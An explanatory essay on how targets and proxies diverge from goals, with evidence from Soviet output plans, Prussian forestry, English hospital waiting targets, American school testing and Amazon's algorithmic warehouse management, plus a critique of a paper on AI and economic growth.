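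Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that the essay seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95 per cent selfish. That wouldn't be enough for the two banks. A manager who valued each pound of her rival's profit at 5p would still stop training, because she would be weighing a loss of £1 million against a benefit worth £100,000 to her. To continue, she would have to value her rival's pounds at more than half her own. Generosity wouldn't save the rats' art either, since generous rats would leave fewer offspring. The objection is stronger where people care about the work itself. In Braganza's model, a moderate concern for the goal was enough to stop the drift.

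Alexander is also too pessimistic about agreements in one of his own examples. He says that no journal has a reason to be the first to require researchers to register their studies in advance, since it would only lose exciting papers to other journals. That may be true of one journal, but in 2004 a group of leading medical journals jointly announced that they would refuse clinical trials that hadn't been registered beforehand. Registrations on the main American site rose by more than 70 per cent between May and October 2005.

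### How profit follows what people want, and where it stops

The medical journal editors could agree on a rule because there were few of them and they knew one another. An economy has millions of firms, and profit largely determines which ones grow.

Profit can be a good proxy. Suppose a baker sells a loaf for £3 after spending £2 on flour, fuel and wages. The buyer would rather have the loaf than anything else £3 could buy. The baker had to outbid other people for the flour, fuel and labour, so £2 is roughly what they were worth elsewhere. The £1 profit is therefore a sign that the baker has turned them into something people want more. A baker whose bread nobody likes will make a loss and close, without anyone having to survey the town.

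This works only if the £2 includes everything the loaf costs other people. From the 1920s, oil refiners added lead to petrol because it was a cheap way to make engines run smoothly. Drivers paid for the petrol, but neither they nor the refiners paid for the damage that lead did to children's brains. Economists call this an *external cost*. A refiner who stopped adding lead when others didn't would have had more expensive petrol to sell, so the practice ended only when governments banned it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

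Profit also reflects only demand backed by money, as Parsons pointed out. Eflornithine cures a form of sleeping sickness that is fatal without treatment, but its manufacturer stopped making it in the 1990s because the patients were mostly poor people in central Africa. In 2000 a cream with the same active ingredient went on sale in the United States to slow the growth of women's facial hair. This could happen without anyone at the company believing that facial hair mattered more than sleeping sickness. Production for sleeping sickness resumed in 2001, after the World Health Organization and Médecins Sans Frontières campaigned for it and the manufacturer agreed to donate the drug.

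A third difficulty is that firms can shape the wants they satisfy. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that when a firm has to create a desire through advertising, satisfying that desire is weak evidence that people are better off. Social media may be a modern case. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American students would need to be paid an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it. The same students would have paid an average of $28 for everybody at their university, including themselves, to give it up. Many users were on TikTok because others were, much as each bank stopped training because the other might. This makes TikTok look more valuable than it is when judged by how much people use it or what they would charge to leave it.

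### GDP and the economic alignment problem

One proxy governments use is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. It grew out of work by the economist Simon Kuznets, who reported to the United States Senate in 1934 that national income had roughly halved since 1929. Until then, officials had tried to follow the Depression through scattered figures such as share prices and railway freight.

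In the same report, Kuznets warned that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". His estimate left out housework, and it didn't reflect how income was shared or how unpleasant people found the work of earning it.

Most officials who use GDP know it is a poor guide to welfare, but they still have good reasons to want it to rise. Tax receipts and jobs tend to rise with it, and lenders judge a government's debt against it. European Union rules limit a government's deficit to 3 per cent of GDP and its debt to 60 per cent. A finance minister who knows this about GDP can therefore be in much the same position as the bank manager who believes in training.

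In 2009 a commission set up by the French president Nicolas Sarkozy and led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended giving more weight to people's wellbeing and less to production. It pointed out that traffic jams can raise GDP because cars burn more petrol. It wanted governments to look at household income and how it is distributed, along with health, unpaid work and the environment, and it didn't think any single number could replace GDP. Many governments now publish figures like these, but much less depends on them than on GDP. A fall in reported life satisfaction doesn't put a country in breach of a borrowing limit, as a fall in GDP can.

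*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) applies this criticism to AI. AI researchers use *alignment* to mean getting AI systems to act in line with people's intentions and values. O'Neill and colleagues argue an economy that pursues endless growth isn't aligned with human wellbeing or a sustainable environment, so AI developed in it probably won't be either. They recommend *satisficing*, which means meeting several minimum needs within environmental limits instead of maximising one quantity.

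The paper's argument linking economic growth to AI is weak. The paper warns that we would be "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal", but companies train AI systems to do tasks and get good ratings, not to raise GDP, and they sell them for profit. Competition for that profit could lead a company to skimp on safety, as the paper also says. This is a better argument, but it depends on rivalry between companies and would apply whether or not national output was growing. Rivalry might even be fiercer without growth, because one company could increase its sales only if others lost some of theirs.

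O'Neill and colleagues expect less of an arms race in a post-growth economy, where democratic or not-for-profit ownership would replace profit-seeking. But a country that made this change alone would be like the bank that trains while its rival doesn't. They suggest an international research institution modelled on CERN, which would help, though they say little about how to persuade the leading countries to join. Satisficing, or aiming to meet minimum standards, is a more useful idea. These standards are proxies too, and officials can find ways to meet them on paper, but selecting moderately on a flawed measure tends to do less harm than pushing it to an extreme.

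Their case against growth also relies on the claim that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their needs. They cite a 2013 book that O'Neill co-wrote, but much of the evidence suggests otherwise. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) found a correlation of about 0.8 between countries' average satisfaction with life and the logarithm of their income per person. Each doubling of income therefore goes with about the same increase in satisfaction, whether it is from $2,000 to $4,000 or from $40,000 to $80,000. In a later study, they looked for an income level at which satisfaction stopped rising and didn't find one.

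The correlation between GDP and happiness across countries doesn't establish that growth makes people happier, because rich countries also tend to be healthier and better governed, which may explain part of it. Americans' average happiness has barely changed since the early 1970s, although income per person has roughly doubled. Costa Rica has about a third of the income per person of the United States, but it came sixth in the 2025 *World Happiness Report*, while the United States came twenty-fourth. So GDP is quite a good guide to which countries have satisfied citizens, especially when comparing poor countries with rich ones, but a much worse guide to whether further growth of a few per cent will benefit people in a rich country.

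The environmental argument is stronger, since pollution is an external cost that GDP doesn't subtract. Even so, an economy can grow while polluting less. Between 1990 and 2022 Britain roughly halved the greenhouse gases it emitted at home while its economy grew by nearly 80 per cent, although part of the fall came from importing goods it used to make.

### What a price leaves people free to decide

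The best defence of markets is that prices let people act on purposes that nobody else knows about. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that an economy's main problem is to use what many different people know, for "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". One person knows that a machine is idle, and another knows that a late delivery will ruin her week. No single mind has all this information, so Hayek denied that the main problem was to calculate the best use of known resources for known ends.

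Marginal Revolution University's *Hayek on the Use of Knowledge in Society* summarises Hayek's main example, the market for tin. If something disrupts the supply, the price goes up, and buyers use less tin or look for substitutes without needing to know what happened. Those who can most easily do without it generally cut back first.

A price, like a call count, leaves out most details of the case. But a manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise can still decide for himself, using what he knows about his customers, whether to pay more, switch to aluminium or stop making the product. The clerk with an hourly target can't use what he knows about the missing payment. In Nguyen's terms, a price allows controlled use, at least by people with enough money to have a choice.

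Robert Jensen (2007) found unusually clear evidence for Hayek's argument among fishermen in Kerala, India. Before they had mobile phones, they sold their catch at the nearest beach market, where they sometimes found too many fish and no buyers, while buyers a few miles away went without. Between 5 and 8 per cent of the daily catch went to waste. With phones, they could call several markets from the sea and sail to the one with the best price. The waste nearly disappeared, their profits rose by about 8 per cent, and consumers paid about 4 per cent less.

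Hayek also answered Galbraith, pointing out in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others, including the desire for literature or music, and that this doesn't make the wants unimportant. He was right that a want doesn't have to be inborn to be worth satisfying. But his answer doesn't cover the students who would have paid to be rid of TikTok, because they themselves judged they would be better off without it.

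O'Neill and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might overcome an old objection to running an economy without markets, that the calculations are too difficult. They cite the investor Marc Andreessen for this objection. Hayek's version is harder to answer, because a faster computer can't use information nobody has entered, and people often discover what they would give up for something only when they have to choose. O'Neill and colleagues would let the public debate the options and vote on them. That could work for deciding how much to spend on hospitals, but it is hard to see how it could work for allocating tin.

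### What selection acts on

Braganza's distinction between firms and whole systems explains much of the disagreement. Markets select among firms, and so tend to eliminate those with bad internal measures. Economists have therefore often assumed that the pay schemes in surviving firms work reasonably well. But nothing comparable selects among whole systems, such as science or the market itself, so they can keep a poor proxy for much longer.

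Even for firms, this correction can be slow. From about 2002, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo were under heavy pressure to sell each customer more products, and many opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank later estimated that they might have opened 3.5 million such accounts. In September 2016 the authorities fined it $185 million. In October its customers opened 44 per cent fewer current accounts than a year earlier, and the bank abandoned its sales targets. It took journalists and regulators more than a decade to tell customers about the practice, and only then did customers punish the bank for serving a bad metric.

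A market serves people well when a firm's survival depends on whether people find that it gave them what they wanted. If survival depends only on the proxy, competition makes firms better at the proxy, whatever happens to the goal. Research on private equity firms, which buy companies to make them more profitable and then sell them, illustrates the difference. Shai Bernstein and Albert Sheen (2016) found that restaurants in Florida became cleaner and safer after private equity firms bought them. Atul Gupta and colleagues found that after private equity firms bought American nursing homes, short-stay patients became about 10 per cent more likely to die during their stay or within 90 days of it.

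A diner who gets a bad meal can go somewhere else next week, but a frail patient often can't judge her care or move, and the government may be paying for it. The same kind of owner, with the same interest in profit, seems to have helped diners and harmed patients. Restaurants and nursing homes differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Braganza probably goes too far in saying that whole systems face no selection. People leave badly run countries when they can, and a government that raises GDP while most people's lives get worse may lose the next election. But each voter has only one vote to judge everything a government has done, and some will judge it by GDP.

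## What happened when public services and planned economies were run by targets?

For some sixty years the Soviet government ran industry by output targets, and its citizens couldn't vote it out if it made their lives worse. Western governments later used a milder form of this method in hospitals and schools. The records from some of these cases are good enough to estimate whether the goal improved along with the proxy.

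### Soviet output plans

The stated goal was a strong industrial economy that met people's needs. Planners used output as the proxy and set each enterprise a target in tonnes, metres, units or roubles. Managers earned bonuses for fulfilling the plan and could be dismissed or, under Stalin, imprisoned for falling short.

Every unit planners used to measure output left something out. When the plan counted tonnes, steelworks rolled their sheets thicker than customers wanted. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained in 1959 that factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could because their output was also measured by weight. If planners counted metres or items instead, factories had a reason to make things thin or small.

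Planners also tended to base next year's target on this year's output, which gave managers a reason to hold back. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Suppose a factory can make 125 tractors in a good year and 115 in a bad one, and its quota is 100. The director gets 1,000 roubles for meeting the quota and 10 more for each extra tractor. If he makes 125, he earns 1,250 roubles, but his quota rises to 125, and one late delivery of steel next year will cost him the whole bonus. If he makes 105, he earns 1,050 and can meet his new quota even in a bad year. He gives up 200 roubles this year to protect next year's 1,000. The country gets twenty fewer tractors, and the planners don't find out that the factory could have made them.

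The numbers are invented, but the economist Alec Nove described the same calculation in 1958. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote his remark that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". They add that if planners respond in the obvious way, by giving every factory the same quota regardless of its past output, the best factories can let their performance slip down to it.

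The system still produced a great deal. Bevan and Hood credit it with industrialising a backward economy and rebuilding it after the Second World War. It's hard to say how much it produced, because the figures came from people whose bonuses depended on them. According to official statistics, national income grew about ninetyfold between 1928 and 1985. In 1987 the economist Grigory Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin published an estimate of six- to sevenfold, which is still substantial growth.

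Few people could correct any of this. The bodies that supervised a factory wanted the same totals it did, so they often let the gaming pass. Newspaper criticism of individual managers seems to have restrained them somewhat, but customers who disliked the steel had no other supplier. Peasants were far worse off. In 1932 the government based its grain collections on harvest estimates that were much too high, and it kept taking grain by force even though it knew people were starving. Both contributed to the famine, in which the historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft estimate that 5.5 to 6.5 million people died.

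### A forest managed for timber

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described a target that did damage in the forests of Prussia and Saxony without anyone cheating. In the late eighteenth century, officials there wanted a steady income from timber, and foresters worked out tables for estimating how much saleable wood a stand of trees contained. They then remade the forest to suit the tables, clearing the undergrowth and planting rows of trees of the same age, often all Norway spruce.

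The first generation of spruce mostly grew very well on soil the old mixed forest had built up. A generation took about eighty years, so the foresters who planted it did not live to see how the next one grew. Scott quotes a German forester, Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production after two or three generations of pure spruce at 20 to 30 per cent. Later foresters tried to replace some of what their predecessors had removed, for example by hanging nesting boxes for birds.

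The evidence for the decline is weaker than its fame suggests. Plochmann's figure describes what foresters had seen on many sites, without similar untouched forests for comparison. Many of the old forests were also in poor condition because people had overcut and overgrazed them. Hans Pretzsch and colleagues (2014) used experimental plots that foresters have measured since the 1870s, and found that the volume of wood in stands of spruce and beech was growing 10 to 30 per cent faster than in 1960, probably because of warmer weather and nitrogen pollution. Planted spruce was therefore not a complete failure, but it did prove fragile. Between 2018 and 2021, Germany lost about 5 per cent of its forest, much of it spruce, to drought, storms and bark beetles.

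The loss to villagers is less doubtful, and it came in less than eighty years. They had used the forest for firewood, grazing, fodder and food, none of which appeared in the tables. They had little say, and many went on taking wood. Prussian courts convicted great numbers of them for it.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) provides the best evidence of the four cases, because England adopted strict targets and Scotland, with much the same health service, did not. The goal was good care without long delays. In 2000 the government announced a maximum wait for planned hospital treatment in England, which it cut in steps from 18 months in 2001 to 6 months at the end of 2005. It published every hospital's results and rated each hospital with up to three stars. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood called "targets and terror", managers of failing hospitals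 could lose their jobs, while successful hospitals got more freedom.

England's reported hospital waiting times improved. The share of emergency department patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody on England's waiting list for planned treatment had waited more than a year, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

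Bevan and Hood then collected evidence that some of this was false. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" their times. Their records showed a spike of arrivals just inside eight minutes and a gap just after it. Some emergency departments kept patients outside in ambulances until they could be sure of seeing them within four hours. Hospitals had to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within twelve hours, and some did this by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In 2004/05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had spent no more than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said so.

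The worst case was at an eye clinic, where a major hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

These examples show that gaming happened, but not how much of the improvement it explains. Bevan and Hood say they can't tell, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, tried to find out using *difference-in-differences*. English and Scottish waiting times had followed similar trends before the policies diverged, so the researchers used the later change in Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the new regime. They attributed the rest of the English change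 to the regime. By this estimate, it cut the share of people waiting more than six months by about 20 per cent, the share waiting more than nine months by about 35 per cent, and the share waiting more than a year by about 60 per cent.

The comparison also showed that Scotland's target, though weak and backed by few penalties, had still led to misleading figures. The published figures left out patients with certain codes, such as those who had postponed an admission or whose cases doctors considered a low priority. These patients made up 28 per cent of everyone waiting in December 2002. The published figures showed almost nobody waiting over a year, but there were a good many when these patients were included.

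In a later paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) looked for harmful side effects of the targets. They used hospitals' records of treated patients rather than the figures the government used to judge managers. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days, from a little over 90, and the 90th-percentile wait fell by 55 days, from about 270. Hospitals admitted 11 per cent more planned patients. The patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer. The death rate within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland; the average rate across both countries was 15.8 per cent.

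Longer waits in Scotland account for more than half of that 13-day gap, so the result assumes that English waits would also have lengthened without the targets. That seems likely, since waits in Wales and Northern Ireland also got worse. England was also increasing its health spending at the time, but the estimate held up when Propper and colleagues allowed for this.

They also compared English hospitals with one another. When the share of a hospital's waiting patients at risk of breaching the target rose by one percentage point, the hospital admitted just under 1 per cent more patients. It also manipulated its waiting list by suspending or removing 2 to 3 per cent more people, whom the target didn't count.

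Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found something similar in emergency departments. Every English hospital had the four-hour target by then, so they had no comparison group like Scotland. Without a target, the number of patients leaving should decline smoothly from one minute to the next, but the records show a large spike just before four hours. They used the size of the spike to estimate how many patients the hospitals hurried through. These patients waited 19 minutes less on average, and hospitals admitted more of them to wards, apparently in some cases just to stop the clock. But 14 per cent fewer of them died within 30 days. The estimate assumes that hospitals didn't pick out unusually healthy patients to hurry, which was true for the characteristics the researchers could check.

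Bevan and Hood had counted a milder version of the same spike as a sign of gaming. Some of it may have been gaming, but the patients involved seem to have benefited. The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Nobody could learn from deaths among treated patients that 25 people went blind because they never got an appointment, or from a list of scandals that thousands of people got their operations sooner.

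### Test scores in American schools

In American schools, the goal was education and the proxy was scores on standardised tests. New leaders of Chicago's public schools made the tests matter much more in 1996, especially for low-achieving pupils. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers who had cheated, for instance by changing pupils' answers.

This kind of cheating leaves two traces. The class's scores jump one year and fall back the next, because the pupils haven't learned anything extra. The answer sheets also look odd, with many pupils giving the same run of answers or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In one suspect class, scores rose by 1.7 years' worth of progress in a year, then fell. The two traces are almost unrelated in honest classes, so cheating is the likely explanation if they often appear together. Jacob and Levitt used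 this pattern to estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year.

The school district allowed some of the classes to be retested under supervision as a check. Scores dropped sharply in the suspect classes, while the others kept their gains. Cheating was also more common where the incentive to cheat was stronger. After 1996 it rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in the rest, and it was rarer in classes where many pupils' scores didn't count.

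Most teachers may have been teaching rather than cheating, even if there was cheating in at least one class in twenty-five. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), by Thomas Dee and the same Brian Jacob, examined whether pupils had learned more. It used a national test given to samples of pupils, which teachers had no reason to rig because the results had no consequences for their schools. No Child Left Behind, a federal law passed in 2001, made every state test its pupils annually and intervene in schools that didn't improve enough. Some states already had such a system, so the law changed little there. Dee and Jacob compared them with states where the system was new.

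Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob found that by 2007 the No Child Left Behind Act had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They found some gains in eighth-grade mathematics, mostly among weaker pupils, and none in fourth-grade reading. In a later study with Nathaniel Schwartz, they found that schools had moved time from science and social studies to reading. The multitask model would predict this, except that the extra time went to reading, where fourth-grade scores hadn't improved.

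Even gains on an honest test are only a proxy for education. David Deming and colleagues (2016) followed Texas pupils of the 1990s to the age of 25. Pupils at high schools that had been in danger of the lowest rating were later more likely to finish a four-year degree, and they earned more. Pupils at schools that had been close to a higher rating did not benefit overall, and the low-scoring pupils among them ended up with less education and lower earnings. Some of these schools had apparently put weak pupils into special education so that their scores wouldn't count. The effect of the tests therefore depended on whether a school found it easier to teach its weakest pupils or to exclude them.

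### What made the harm worse

In all four cases, the goal and the proxy rose together at first, at least for the people who had set the target. What happened next differed from case to case, and three other differences between the cases may help explain why.

| Case | Penalty for missing the target | What the target left out | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet industry | Lost bonus or job, sometimes prison | Quality, and whether anyone needed the product | Customers with no other supplier |
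| German forests | Lost revenue for the state | Soil, wildlife and villagers' uses | Villagers with little political power |
| English hospitals | Dismissal and bad publicity | Follow-up care and much clinical quality | Patients, doctors, journalists and voters |
| American schools | Sanctions on the school | Other subjects and long-term results | Parents, school districts and outside researchers |

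Comparisons within each case are more informative than comparisons across the four, which differ in too many other ways for us to separate these causes. The evidence is strongest for stakes. Cheating rose in the Chicago classrooms where the stakes had risen and not elsewhere, and English hospitals took more people off their lists when they were closer to missing the target. The forests are an exception, because they were damaged even though no forester faced penalties anything like a Soviet manager's.

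Unmeasured work suffered most when it competed with measured work for the same staff time. New and returning eye patients needed the same doctors, so seeing more of one group left less time for the other. Heart-attack patients and people waiting for a new hip compete less directly, which may be why hospitals could treat more hip patients without neglecting heart-attack patients. Propper and colleagues suggest that the targets also succeeded because nearly everyone, including staff, agreed that waits were too long, hospitals had several years' notice of each target, and there was extra money to reorganise.

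Complaints worked best when they came from someone the government had to listen to. Another NHS target required family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, so many practices stopped booking appointments more than 48 hours ahead. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, about this on television, and he appeared not to have known. At Stafford Hospital, where mostly elderly patients went without food, water and basic nursing between 2005 and 2009, relatives complained for years before anyone acted. The public inquiry concluded in 2013 that the hospital's board had put waiting targets, its finances and its hopes of a higher status ahead of acceptable care.

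### What the famous cases leave out

Most of what people say about targets comes from famous cases, and cases usually become famous because something went wrong. The best-known Soviet story, in which a factory fulfils its plan by making one gigantic nail, comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. Such stories can establish that a kind of failure is possible, but we can't use them to estimate how often targets fail, because nobody has counted the targets that worked.

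Reviews that gather every study of one kind of scheme are less prone to this bias. Doran, Maurer and Ryan describe several such reviews of paying doctors and hospitals for performance. One, covering 32 studies, found that payments generally improved the tasks they rewarded, but there was little evidence that patients ended up healthier. Another drew on 22 earlier reviews and reached much the same conclusion, with the caveat that other reforms had often started at the same time. So, at least in health care, the proxy typically seems to improve while the effect on the goal is small or too hard to detect. The eye clinic and the 14 per cent fall in deaths seem to be less typical.

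Even these reviews cover only schemes that somebody chose to evaluate, usually where good data already existed. This probably makes targets look better than they are, because they tend to harm what nobody records. Propper and colleagues could count deaths among patients whom hospitals had treated, but they acknowledge that some people removed from the waiting lists may never have had hospital treatment. Their results leave out anyone in that group who is still living with a bad hip.

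## What happens at work when software sets the pace and the targets?

A hospital manager in 2003 might have seen her waiting-list figures once a month. In an Amazon warehouse, software can update a worker's figures every few seconds and start disciplinary action if they are too low. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, pace, monitor or rate work, or to discipline workers. It does much of what Frederick Taylor wanted his planning office to do. Amazon has used it on warehouse staff for years, and in 2026 the company also began ranking its software engineers by how much AI they used, but shut the ranking down within months.

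### From a scan to a warning

Most of the public detail about Amazon's system comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee (HELP). The staff worked under the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of the company.

In a warehouse with robots, a picker stands at a workstation while machines bring shelves to her. A screen shows her which item to take. She scans it and puts it in a bin, and the scan records who handled what and when.

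Amazon's software calculates several measures from these records. The time between one scan and the next is her *takt time*, a term from manufacturing. One worker had to keep his average to 13 seconds or less over a whole shift, and the clock kept running while he stretched, spoke to a colleague or dealt with a broken machine. The number of items she handles in an hour is her *rate*. Workers told the committee that expected rates reached 450 items an hour for picking and 600 for sealing small packages, or one every six seconds. If she stops scanning without a reason the company accepts, she builds up *idle time*.

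Amazon then compares workers with each other. One packer received a message that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour between six and eleven in the morning, which ranked her 8th out of 63. Each week Amazon also compares workers who do the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5 per cent may get an automatic write-up. Repeated write-ups end in dismissal, although Amazon told the committee that this happens to very few people.

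Somebody is always in the slowest 5 per cent, however fast everyone works. In 2020 Amazon flagged these workers only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less, so it would flag no one if everyone worked faster than that. The committee couldn't establish whether that condition still applied.

Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. It says it bases its expectations on what workers at each site achieve in a given week, so it asks only for what most of them have shown they can do. That is probably fairer than a number from head office, but if everyone speeds up to stay out of the bottom group, the expectation rises too. A Soviet factory director could protect himself from rising targets by hiding what his factory could produce, but a warehouse picker can't hide much because a scanner records her work. Slowing down will help her only if her colleagues slow down too.

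Managers still make some of the decisions, but they are measured too. In December 2023 one worker explained that 48 minutes of idle time in a morning came from several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, then issued a written warning for the other 34. Amazon required junior managers in at least several warehouses to question the slowest workers every shift. One manager told the committee that she disliked pressing someone who might be having a bad day, but her own superiors judged her by her team's results.

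### How common this is

Amazon isn't unusual in using software to manage people. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). It asked whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

| Share of managers whose firms use tools to: | Do any of these | Instruct | Monitor | Evaluate |
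|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The four European countries ranged from 76 per cent in Italy to 81 per cent in France. American firms also used more of the tools. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15.

These figures are easy to misread because the OECD's definition is broad enough to include a program that draws up the weekly rota, even one that doesn't use AI. Tools that penalise poor work were much rarer. Across all six countries, 14 per cent of managers reported having them, compared with 23 per cent for tools that reward good work.

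Sixty per cent of managers thought the software had improved their own decisions, usually because it gave them more information or let them decide faster. But nearly two-thirds of those who used it had at least one worry. The most common, each raised by about 27 or 28 per cent, were that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, that managers couldn't follow the software's logic, and that it didn't adequately protect workers' health. Workers have little chance of challenging logic that their managers can't follow, and some don't know that the software is being used. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* describes a union survey in which 34 per cent of respondents, mostly in technology and telecommunications, didn't know whether their employer used such tools.

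### Pace and injuries at Amazon

The Senate HELP Committee calculated that the injury rate in Amazon's warehouses was more than 30 per cent above the industry average in 2023, based on figures that employers file with the federal government. In each of the previous seven years, Amazon's rate was nearly twice the rate in other companies' warehouses.

Amazon prefers to compare its injury rate with that of warehouses that employ more than 1,000 people. According to The Nation (2024), its rate of 6.5 injuries per 100 workers is close to the average for that group. But Amazon employs 79 per cent of the group's workers, according to the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy organisation cited in Fast Company's *Amazon Says Its Warehouses Have Become Safer*, so the average mostly reflects Amazon's own rate.

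Official records also miss a lot of pain. *Pain Points* (2023), from the University of Illinois Chicago's Center for Urban Economic Development, surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 42 states, and 41 per cent said they had been injured while working at Amazon. In the same survey, 69 per cent said they had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion (Fortune, 2023). People in pain may have been more likely to answer an online survey, so the true shares could be lower.

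None of this shows that the pace causes the injuries. The best evidence comes from Amazon's own researchers. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the company stopped writing workers up for slow work and let them take unlimited unpaid time off. Injuries fell steeply. In eight weeks of that year, Amazon's injury rate was below the latest available industry average, which hadn't happened in any week before 2020.

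An internal team called Project Soteria tried to find out why. It examined 42 possible influences, using data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. Injuries rose with the number of items people handled an hour and the total weight they lifted. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for working too slowly, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. The team asked to keep the pause on write-ups while it investigated further. Senior managers refused and asked for ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". The write-ups resumed in October 2020.

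The study has three limitations. A worker whose back already hurts may slow down, get a write-up and only then report the injury, in which case the write-up didn't cause it. A worker who can stay at home without penalty may rest a sore shoulder and never report it, so part of the fall in reported injuries may reflect less reporting. Warehouse managers also issued more write-ups for attendance, behaviour and safety during the pause, so the threat of discipline remained.

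Amazon rejects the study, saying that its economists found the methods flawed and that it never used the results. It also cites a judge in Washington state who heard six weeks of testimony and ruled that the state hadn't shown the pace of work to be hazardous. Amazon says the ruling stood on appeal.

Amazon also argues that if speed caused injuries, injuries should have risen as its deliveries got faster. Instead, its rate of recordable injuries fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023. But Amazon says deliveries got faster because it moved products closer to customers and cut the number of steps in between. If so, deliveries could speed up without people working faster, and the fall in injuries is weak evidence of what happens to a picker who goes from 280 items an hour to 340.

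In 2021 a second internal team, Project Elderwand, calculated how many items a picker could handle in a shift before her risk of back injury rose. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* puts the limit at 1,940 items. At 282 items an hour, the rate Project Soteria took as current, she would reach it in just under seven hours of a ten-hour shift. Amazon tested a way to keep workers below the limit but decided against it. The committee's staff point out that the test looked at the effect on customers, while Amazon says the forced breaks it tried didn't work.

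The pace probably contributes to injuries, because repetition is a well-known cause of back and shoulder trouble and Amazon's own analysts found the pattern in a very large set of records. How much it contributes is still unclear. Amazon could settle much of the dispute by letting outside researchers repeat the analysis.

### What watching does to work

Close monitoring can also stop people from improving how they work. Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) describes a huge mobile phone factory in China with an open floor, where managers could see every production line. Bernstein arranged for students to take jobs on the lines, and they reported that their colleagues had worked out quicker methods but went back to the official ones whenever a manager came near, because hiding an improvement was less trouble than explaining it.

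Bernstein then hung curtains around a few randomly chosen lines. The factory still counted each line's output, but managers could no longer watch the work from across the floor. Output on the curtained lines rose by about 10 to 15 per cent and stayed up for the months the experiment lasted.

The result is a reason to avoid watching how people work, but not a reason to stop counting what they produce. Amazon does both. One of its audit forms had managers check whether a packer took less than one second to read her screen. A worker inspected that closely has little room to try a different method, even one that would raise her rate. But the experiment involved only a few lines in one factory, and the workers behind the curtains also knew and trusted one another.

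Wider evidence suggests that electronic monitoring at work usually does little to improve performance. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples, with about 23,000 people in all, and found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance. The correlation with stress was 0.11, which is real but small. These averages cover many kinds of monitoring, so they may hide some that help and others that do serious harm.

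It may also matter whether a person or a program monitors workers. In four experiments by Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024), people generally felt they had less autonomy when an algorithm monitored them than when a person did, and in two of the experiments they did worse at coming up with ideas. In the last, participants imagined working in a call centre, and they minded the algorithm less when it was meant to help them improve than when it was meant to judge them. Imagining a job for a few minutes is very different from doing it for years, so these results are better evidence of how people first react than of how they adapt.

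Asking workers what they want may help too. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez tested versions of a simulated system with workers from three German manufacturers. She found that consulting them could improve the jobs without reducing productivity.

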